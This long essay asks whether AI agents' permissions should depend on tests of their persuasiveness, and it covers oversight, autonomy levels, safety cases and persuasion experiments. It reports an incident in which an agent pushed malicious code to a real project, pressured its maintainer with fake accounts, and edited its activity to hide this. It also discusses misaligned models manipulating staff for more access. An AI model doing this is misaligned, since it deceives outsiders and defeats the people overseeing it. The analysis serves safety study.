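# Should an AI agent's autonomy depend on how well it can persuade people?

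## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools as well as producing text. It can edit files, run commands, browse the web or send email, and it can work for hours. Someone has to decide how much of this it may do without a person's approval. One proposal would base that decision on a measurement of how well the underlying model can persuade, manipulate or deceive the people who supervise it.

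A coding agent can illustrate the proposal. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers one called Copilot cloud agent. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent makes a branch (a separate copy of the code), writes the fix there and opens a pull request, which asks the project's programmers to merge the branch into the main version. The agent cannot push code to the main version itself. Some projects require approvals before any merge. In those projects, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the programmer who asked for the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve the merge.

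That reviewer reads both the code and what the agent has written about it. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the agent describes its changes in the pull request and responds to reviewers' comments with a new version. If the project's owner wanted to let the agent merge small fixes alone, they would ask how often its code breaks and how much harm a bad merge could do. Under the proposal, the owner would also ask whether the model could talk a competent reviewer into approving a change they ought to reject, and if so, whether the agent should get less freedom than an equally good coding agent that could not.

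### Ways to influence an overseer

The reviewer in that example is the agent's overseer, which means any person or AI system that approves, reviews or can stop an agent's actions. An agent can influence an overseer's decision in several ways, and the everyday words for them overlap. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers usable definitions. Persuasion is the broad term for influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change what someone believes or does and that the person can at least in theory resist. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by playing on a known bias. Deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, is a kind of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion,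 because a threat or an irresistible incentive leaves the person no real choice.

For example, an agent might want a reviewer to approve a pull request in which one of two hundred tests fails. An agent that uses rational persuasion attaches the log, shows that the same test was failing before the fix, and argues that the merge is safe. A manipulative agent might write, truthfully, that the release closes in ten minutes and four colleagues are waiting, and mention the failing test in the last line of a long message. Every sentence is accurate, but the message works because hurried people skim. A deceptive agent reports that all two hundred tests passed. Deleting the failing test and then reporting that every remaining test passes would also be deception if the aim is to leave the reviewer with a false belief about the code. A coercive agent threatens to send the reviewer's private messages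 to a manager unless the reviewer approves.

The boundaries are less clear than these examples suggest. Some writers count threats as persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge, while others use the word only for rational argument. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden from its target. Real conversations can mix different kinds of influence. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise while also shaming a client about their body. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to intend to persuade or manipulate someone. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output does not require intent. It covers output that is likely to change beliefs or behaviour, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

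A rule about persuasion, unlike a rule about manipulation, would count an excellent honest argument against the agent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model attempts manipulation under given conditions, from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs and behaviour move after they talk to it. The paper calls the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because a change of mind may come from a combination of fair and unfair cues.

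### What an agent may do alone

Autonomy means what an agent may do, and for how long, without a human decision. In actual products, it looks more like a list of permissions, each covering a specific action or resource, than a single setting that runs from low to high. GitHub's coding agent, for example, can work in only one project and push code to only one branch. It receives only the project's stored passwords and keys that someone has added specifically for it, and a firewall limits which outside computers it can reach. Automated workflows, which are scripts that run when code changes and may have access to secrets, don't run until someone with the right to change the code approves them. An owner can remove this approval requirement without changing the other restrictions.

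Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a general permission mode for each session, and users can add rules that allow a particular tool, block it or require the agent to ask first. According to Anthropic, a rule that blocks a tool holds in every mode, including the one that skips almost every other check. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software around a working agent typically also caps its number of steps, spending and running time.

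Permissions can even conflict within one product, in which case no single level of autonomy describes it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action under a permission setting, while ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

A scale is still a useful summary, and several exist. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes between levels, while the model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same.

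| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the research. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work, often in parallel. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
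| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or wants sign-off on a consequential step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes alone. The user can read its activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. |

Engineers have graded automation like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operating undersea machines. Other scales for AI, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects, grade the agent's performance on tasks or its role towards the user. The five levels instead grade the user's role, which keeps autonomy separate from ability. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a weak one may run unattended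 on a simple job. A rule about how much autonomy to grant is only useful if autonomy can be set separately from ability.

Autonomy in this sense also differs from the power to affect things. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but can affect very little, while an agent with many tools that checks in constantly has little autonomy but can affect a lot. GitHub's coding agent probably fits level 4 best, although a reviewer's comments can send it back to revise, which is closer to level 3. But "level 4" doesn't specify which actions need approval, and a rule for granting permissions would consist mostly of those details.

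Wherever a person keeps a say, the designer also has to choose when that say comes. Zhou and colleagues describe three common patterns:

- Approval before the action: the agent stops and waits for a yes. GitHub's agent does this before its workflows run.
- Review after the action: the agent acts, and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the programmer looks over the changes later.
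- Escalation on a risk signal: the agent runs alone until it meets, say, sensitive data, an irreversible step or its own low confidence, and then halts to ask.

A pull request combines two of these, because the reviewer sees the code after the agent has written it but approves or rejects the merge before it happens.

The overseer can be software rather than a person. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on several subscription plans so that an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

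### Where capability thresholds come from

The proposal's other main idea, the capability threshold, comes from efforts to keep AI from helping people build weapons or attack computer systems. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the first three detailed company policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The dangers they covered included biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research.

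*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of the threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability". Reaching it signals that the existing safeguards leave more risk than before and that the company needs to upgrade them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company who works only remotely. By setting the level in advance, the developer commits to an interpretation of the test score before anyone has seen it.

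*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, treats its biological threshold as the point at which a model may require further assessment, stronger safeguards or both, so crossing a threshold does not always bring an immediate restriction. Lawmakers have often used a cruder proxy for ability, the amount of computation used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold at 10^26.

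The proposal applies the idea of a weapons threshold to persuasion, but the risk and the response are different. A weapons threshold concerns the help a model might give a malicious outsider, and when a model reaches it, the company guards the model's files more closely and tightens the conditions of its release. Under the proposal, the person at risk is the overseer, and a high persuasion score changes what the agent may do.

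### The rule

The proposal then comes down to a rule: test results and a deployment setting go in, and a set of permissions comes out. An autonomy gate is any rule that grants or withholds permissions according to test results. Write it as

G(t, s) = P

where t stands for the results of tests for persuasion, manipulation and deception, s for the setting, and P for the permissions that the agent receives. The setting includes the agent's tools, the harm it could do with them, and who oversees it. That last item matters because tests on human subjects bear most directly on human reviewers. They may reveal little about whether the same model could get past an automated classifier.

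This is a rule about persuasive skill in particular because, in a fixed setting, a higher persuasion score may never add permissions, though it may leave them unchanged. In symbols, if t₂ shows more skill than t₁, then G(t₂, s) ⊆ G(t₁, s). For example, suppose two coding agents program equally well, but one is far more persuasive. On a live banking system, both may run tests and edit their own branches, but only the less persuasive agent may merge small fixes alone. On a practice project that nobody depends on, both may merge.

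An owner who learns that an agent is very persuasive might require a person to approve more of its actions, but the agent could persuade that person to approve them. So P has to specify which actions are forbidden even with a person's approval and what kind of check applies to the rest, as well as when the agent must ask.

The closest published proposal to the gate is the "autonomy certificate" from Feng and colleagues, a digital document that states the highest level, from 1 to 5, at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent, with evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level, to an outside body such as a government institute or a nonprofit. That body would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passes. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer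 would have to repeat the procedure. The certificate is structured much like the gate, but it gives a single level instead of the gate's list, and its tests check how much the agent involves its user and don't measure persuasion.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. Part of their remedy is to give each agent the fewest permissions its task requires, which doesn't depend on a persuasion score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. Under the persuasion rule, by contrast, agents that score high on persuasion get less autonomy.

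A persuasion score could feed into three decisions that are easy to confuse. One is whether to release a model at all, which affects everyone who might use it, in any product. At GitHub, a review board makes this decision before a new model reaches users, separately from the limits on branches and secrets.

Whether a model may persuade its users concerns those users, and many of them want it to. El-Sayed and colleagues mention educational coaching and weight management as services in which people seek persuasion out. The law is stricter about manipulation, but Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

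The autonomy gate determines only how much an agent may do unsupervised, which is a question about the overseer's control over its actions. Whether to release a model and whether to let it persuade people are separate questions, and the three answers can differ for the same model. A company might release a model, let it persuade users of a health app to exercise more, and refuse to let it merge code without review. The same company might forbid its coding agent to try to persuade anyone but let it run all night in a sealed test environment.

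## How persuasion can weaken human checks on an agent

A programmer can let a coding agent work all night without trusting it completely, because somebody will read the code in the morning and can reject it. People grant many permissions this way. An agent is allowed to draft payments because a clerk has to release them, or to answer customers because a manager can correct a wrong answer and switch the agent off. These permissions are safe partly because a person can refuse what the agent proposes, correct what it has done, or stop it.

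The power to check an agent only helps if the person who has it uses it when they should. A reviewer who relies partly on the agent's account of a long pull request may approve a bad change if that account is persuasive enough. The owner then faces more risk, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed.

An agent can weaken human checks without being hostile. It might misread a bug report, write the wrong fix and defend it so well that the reviewer gives up a correct objection. A misaligned agent, one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, is more dangerous because its bad requests would serve that goal. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers such an agent inside the company that built it. Employees there can widen the agent's access, so it could persuade one of them instead of breaking into a system.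 In one scenario, a model that helps with safety research earns the researchers' trust over many conversations, then asks for broader access on the grounds that it would speed up the work.

### Risk as a product

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that misaligned systems are likely to attempt manipulation, that the attempts are likely to succeed unless companies prepare for them, and that success could be catastrophic. Each claim corresponds to one factor in a simple product:

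Risk = a × q × H

The expected loss is a × q × H, where a is the chance that the agent presses for something its overseer ought to refuse, q is the chance that the overseer gives in, and H is the harm that the agent's permissions allow. Suppose that in a given month a is 1%, q is 10%, and the worst merge the agent could make would cost $1 million. The expected loss is then $1,000. If the agent were far more persuasive, with q at 50%, the expected loss would rise to $5,000. Cutting the agent's permissions so that the worst merge would cost only $200,000 would bring it back to $1,000. An autonomy gate based on persuasion lowers H in this way when tests suggest that q is high.

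Persuasive skill adds little risk, even when q is very high, if the agent almost never makes a bad request or can reach nothing of value. But the factors in the product may not be independent, since an agent might try persuasion more often if it is likely to work.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment is acceptably safe. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three kinds of argument for one about manipulation:

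- An inability argument holds that the model would fail even if it tried, because it does badly on manipulation tests when the testers have worked hard to bring out its full ability. This is a claim about q.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model would not try, which is a claim about a. They judge the current methods for showing this largely insufficient. A model may behave well in a staged temptation because it recognises the test.
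- A control argument grants that the model might try and might be good at it, and holds that other safeguards would intercept the attempt before it did unacceptable harm. Depending on the safeguard, this lowers q or H.

In 2025 they thought inability arguments would do for the models of the time, and expected companies to need the other two as models improved. Particular safeguards fit the same product:

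| Safeguard | Factor it mainly lowers | Whose judgement it depends on while the agent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the model against deception, or telling it what is off limits | Chance of an attempt | No overseer's |
| Training reviewers, or adding a second one | Chance of success | The reviewers' |
| Monitoring the agent's messages for manipulation | Chance of success | The monitor's, and that of whoever responds to its alerts |
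| Cutting off access to the main code, the internet or payments | Harm | That of whoever can restore the access |
| Backups that make an action reversible | Harm | That of whoever decides to reverse it |

### Why more approvals may not be enough

The obvious response to a worrying agent is to make it ask permission more often. If the agent could previously merge code alone, an approval step is an improvement, because a bad merge now goes through only if the agent persuades the reviewer to approve it. Removing the agent's ability to merge at all would be safer still, because the reviewer's approval would then not be enough to get the code merged.

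Human approval is a weaker check when the agent can keep asking. Suppose a reviewer approves 2% of bad requests and the agent makes fifty of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the agent. If the reviewer shut the agent down after half of the refusals, the chance of even one success would stay below 4% however many requests the agent was willing to make. An owner who adds approvals should therefore also decide what happens after a suspicious request, since a refusal alone leaves the agent free to try again.

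Even harmless requests for approval matter, because each one puts the agent in contact with the reviewer and gives the reviewer another reason to trust it. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a model could use its history with an employee to tailor its arguments to that person's motives and biases. Requiring an agent to ask before every action therefore limits its autonomy but also gives it far more chances to persuade.

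Persuading a reviewer doesn't get an agent past a restriction that holds whatever the reviewer decides. If the agent has no password for the payment system, it can't make a payment even if it convinces the clerk who reviews its requests. But someone can usually lift such a restriction, and the agent may be able to contact that person. If the reviewer can switch off a firewall from the same window where the agent asks for access, the firewall is hardly stronger than an approval prompt. If only a separate team can change the firewall, after a day's delay and with two signatures, the agent would have to persuade several people it may have no way to contact.

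An owner can also keep the approval step but make it harder for the agent to influence. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest managing what information passes between a model and employees, and how employees see it. For example, a reviewer might get the test results straight from the testing system before reading the agent's account of them. The paper also suggests monitoring conversations for manipulation and making people and technical systems more resistant to it. A person still makes the decision under all of these measures, so they reduce q but don't eliminate it.

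### Overseers can get worse without manipulation

Reviewers may let bad actions through even when the agent has no persuasive skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who repeatedly approve an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving (approval fatigue). They also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they agree with its decision more readily if they see it before forming their own.

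People can also lose the skills they need to oversee an agent, which is a more lasting problem than tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues connect agents to an irony of automation that the researcher Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted a coding agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who learns a task with an agent's help may never learn enough to check the agent's work.

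It is hard to decide how often an agent should ask its reviewer for help. Constant requests tire the reviewer, while rare ones leave the reviewer out of practice and unfamiliar with the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses that make people think, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that maintains their expertise.

This position paper draws on studies of automation, writing, coding and other tasks, along with users' own reports. It gives good reason to expect reviewers to get worse over time, but doesn't estimate how much worse a reviewer of agents would be after six months, for example. Even so, it suggests that q depends on both the agent and its overseer. For the same model, q might be higher a year after release, even if the model is no more persuasive, because the people who review its work have become less careful. A persuasion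 test on new volunteers would not detect that increase.

### An agent that pressured an outsider

An agent with few overseers may still deal with many other people, and some of them can do things that it can't. A bank clerk can move money, and the maintainer of a software project can merge code into it. If the agent can write to such people, they might do harm at its request that it couldn't do itself, so a list of the agent's own permissions understates the harm it could cause.

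Something close to this happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well models could attack computer systems by having agents try to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It routinely did both in its cyber tests to show the most a model could do.

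AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

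The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the malicious code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or to avoid outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think the fault fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task.

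The incident is evidence that Mythos 5 attempted persuasion, but not that it was especially good at it, since the maintainer wasn't persuaded. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, though not all of these were attempts to persuade somebody. The outcome depended heavily on one person's refusal, and AISI wrote that in several cases it rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Removing internet access would have protected the maintainer however persuasive the agent was, and AISI has since decided that its testers must justify such access each time.

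AISI and Anthropic published further accounts on 23 October. AISI (2026) treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits), but insists that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had turned off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. Anthropic nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

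### Replaying the incident

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

During long tasks, software periodically summarizes the agent's work so far, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to sixteen clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. In separate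 runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications about the maintainer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it continued preparing or carrying out the attack in all 25 runs, even with all sixteen clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). The researchers note that such instructions would normally come from the developer or user rather than from a summary, so the rate might differ in ordinary use.

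Mythos 5 was not the only model to do this. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Still, asking a model what it ought to do is a poor substitute for testing its behavior.

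Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, because the invalid reasons it gave always favoured continuing. It took the presence of a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. According to the same investigation, an automated monitor that reviewed transcripts after the fact would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. Replacing a human reviewer with a classifier doesn't remove the problem of persuasion if the classifier relies on the agent's own explanation.

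To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

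The reasons for stopping matter as much as the rates. In their reasoning, newer Claude models that held back mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but those obstacles may be part of the reason, and the researchers suggest that such models might attack more often where attacking is easier. If they are right, more skill or wider permissions could make these models more likely to attempt an attack, as well as more likely to succeed.

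Models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, in at most 1% of runs. They also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. When deciding how much freedom to give one of the newer models, an owner can't yet treat its low rate as an estimate of a.

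### Could superhuman persuasion defeat every human check?

A careful maintainer was enough to stop Mythos 5, but some researchers expect later models to be much harder to refuse. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that models already persuade within the human range, may soon exceed the best humans, and could use that ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. An AI system with no army or factories would need people to give it resources, or at least not to switch it off, and persuasion is one way to get them to do so.

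Linch calls an AI's persuasion superhuman if the AI is clearly better than the most gifted human persuaders on several important dimensions. One example is an AI much better at politics than Bill Clinton. The term doesn't mean hypnosis or irresistible arguments, but it does include building relationships over time and changing what people expect others to do. For example, a general may join a coup because he has come to believe that all the other generals will.

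Even a very gifted persuader, though, needs access to the right person and enough of that person's attention. Expert advisers to heads of government often exaggerate the importance of their own field. They influence decisions but rarely control them, because the leader also hears from their rivals and can usually choose to do nothing. A code reviewer is in an even stronger position, since rejecting a pull request takes little effort and another reviewer can also check the code. Under those conditions, a large increase in persuasive skill might raise q only a little.

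Linch concedes that strong laboratory results have so far had little visible effect on the world, and that industries that depend on persuasion have not adopted language models unusually fast. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. If it arrives afterward, the first superhuman persuaders might have many other powerful abilities, and a rule that based autonomy only on tests of persuasion would miss much of the danger.

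Limits on access and attention protect people less when they work with the same agent all day. Dassanayake and colleagues expect models inside AI companies to deal with staff in many roles and at every level, so a misaligned model would have many people it could try to persuade. If the agent also summarises their documents and does work they no longer fully understand, it influences what gets their attention, and its advice becomes harder to refuse. Whether this counts as persuasion depends partly on the definition. Linch's broad sense includes influence built up through a long relationship, but a test based on a single conversation would not measure it. Staff might also defer to the agent because it has usually been right, and then even a model with modest persuasive skill could get a dangerous request approved.

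The owner controls some of these conditions. An agent has much less opportunity to persuade people if it can write only to an assigned reviewer, in a pull request the reviewer opens when they have time, than if it takes part in every staff conversation. Contacting people is itself a permission that an autonomy gate can withhold.

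## Tests of how far models change people's minds

An owner who wants to set an agent's permissions by its persuasive skill needs a rough estimate of q, the chance that an overseer gives in to a request they should refuse. The large experiments on AI persuasion address the easier question of how far members of the public change an opinion, or how much money they give away, after a short text conversation with a model.

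### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers in these experiments ask for each participant's opinion twice. The participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposal for a government policy, from 0 to 100, has a conversation, and then rates the same statement again. If researchers instead asked people whether a chatbot had changed their minds, the answers would be hard to trust, because people may misremember what they thought before or try to please the researchers.

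A computer decides at random who talks to whom. With enough participants, the groups will be much the same on average before the conversation, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the conversation itself. One group usually gets a control conversation, which is a chat about something unrelated. Ratings can drift when people give them twice, and the control group shows by how much. The persuasive effect is then

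effect = average final rating after the persuasive chat − average final rating after the control chat

with a statistical adjustment for where each person started. Suppose both groups begin at 45, the people who talked to the model end at 60, and the control group ends at 47. The effect is 13 percentage points, not 15. This doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter of them might have moved by 52 while the rest stayed put.

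Early tests mostly found models about as persuasive as people. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that Claude 3 scored roughly level with humans on a 2024 Anthropic benchmark, and that raters hired by OpenAI placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In another 2024 experiment, people who believed conspiracy theories talked to GPT-4. Their belief fell by 20% and stayed lower two months later, but the experiment had no human persuaders for comparison.

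### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against much tougher human opponents. The team, which includes researchers at AISI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with either a human or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and was not told which it was. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

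The human persuaders ranged from random survey workers to people who argue competitively. One group were the top performers in a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 contestants. Another group were 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI, and the best of them won £1,000.

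| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, even the best human, a coached debater, seems to have been less persuasive than the AI, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

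The coached debaters were 43 members of the original group who returned for a rematch. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's mind, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which is small enough to be chance.

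Coaching may have cut the AI's lead over the debaters by about a third, from 6.0 points to 4.1, although part of that drop could be noise. The table's figure of 4.6 points before coaching isn't comparable with the 4.1, because it uses the AI's average across three experiments, while the 4.1 uses only the AI's result in the coached debaters' own experiment.

Answering a survey doesn't require people to give anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch thinks the result overstates the AI's advantage, because people may treat a fraction of a pound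 differently from a real donation. That's a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, though only when the stakes were tiny.

### Why the AI won

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6.

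The same models, arguing about the same proposals, lost their entire advantage over the best humans when they had to write as little and as slowly as humans do. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted as many turns as those with the fast one, so the loss wasn't caused by people getting bored and leaving. The AI's advantage also didn't come from a rhetorical trick that works in a short message. A cap on message length is therefore an obvious candidate for a safeguard.

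The extra words were mostly facts, or claims that looked like facts. An automated system picked out every checkable claim and searched the web to check it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

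Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well (75% of the variation). Participants were also bad at noticing errors. How much they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study by AISI and others that had similar results. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models, and the models that put more facts in their answers were more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Conversations were about 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

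The claim-counting explanation is probably broadly right, but the experiment changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims on its own. Judging by how much coaching raised their count, the coached debaters also seem to have made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. So something besides the number of claims must have helped the humans. The data also don't show why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

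The distinction matters for code reviewers, who can check a claim about a test by running the test. One decisive fact should outweigh any number of weak ones, but checking 37 claims could take all morning. Reviewers who assume that a long, detailed pull request means the agent was thorough are using the same shortcut that may have misled the survey participants.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could not distinguish the 0.4-point effect from zero. In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the researchers detected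 no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

Most of the change wore off, although the AI kept a lead of 1.5 points. The change that lasted is some evidence that participants weren't only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, but it is so small that a single conversation with an AI months earlier would rarely decide how somebody votes.

Persuasion that fades can still undermine oversight, because a reviewer only has to be persuaded long enough to approve a request. A voter persuaded in March has until November to change back, but by the time a reviewer reconsiders, the agent may have deleted the database or sent the payment. Decay helps when an action is easy to reverse, or when a rule imposes a delay between the agent's argument and the decision. None of the participants had a series of conversations with the same AI about the same request, so the follow-up doesn't show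 whether repetition would sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Does manipulation work better than argument?

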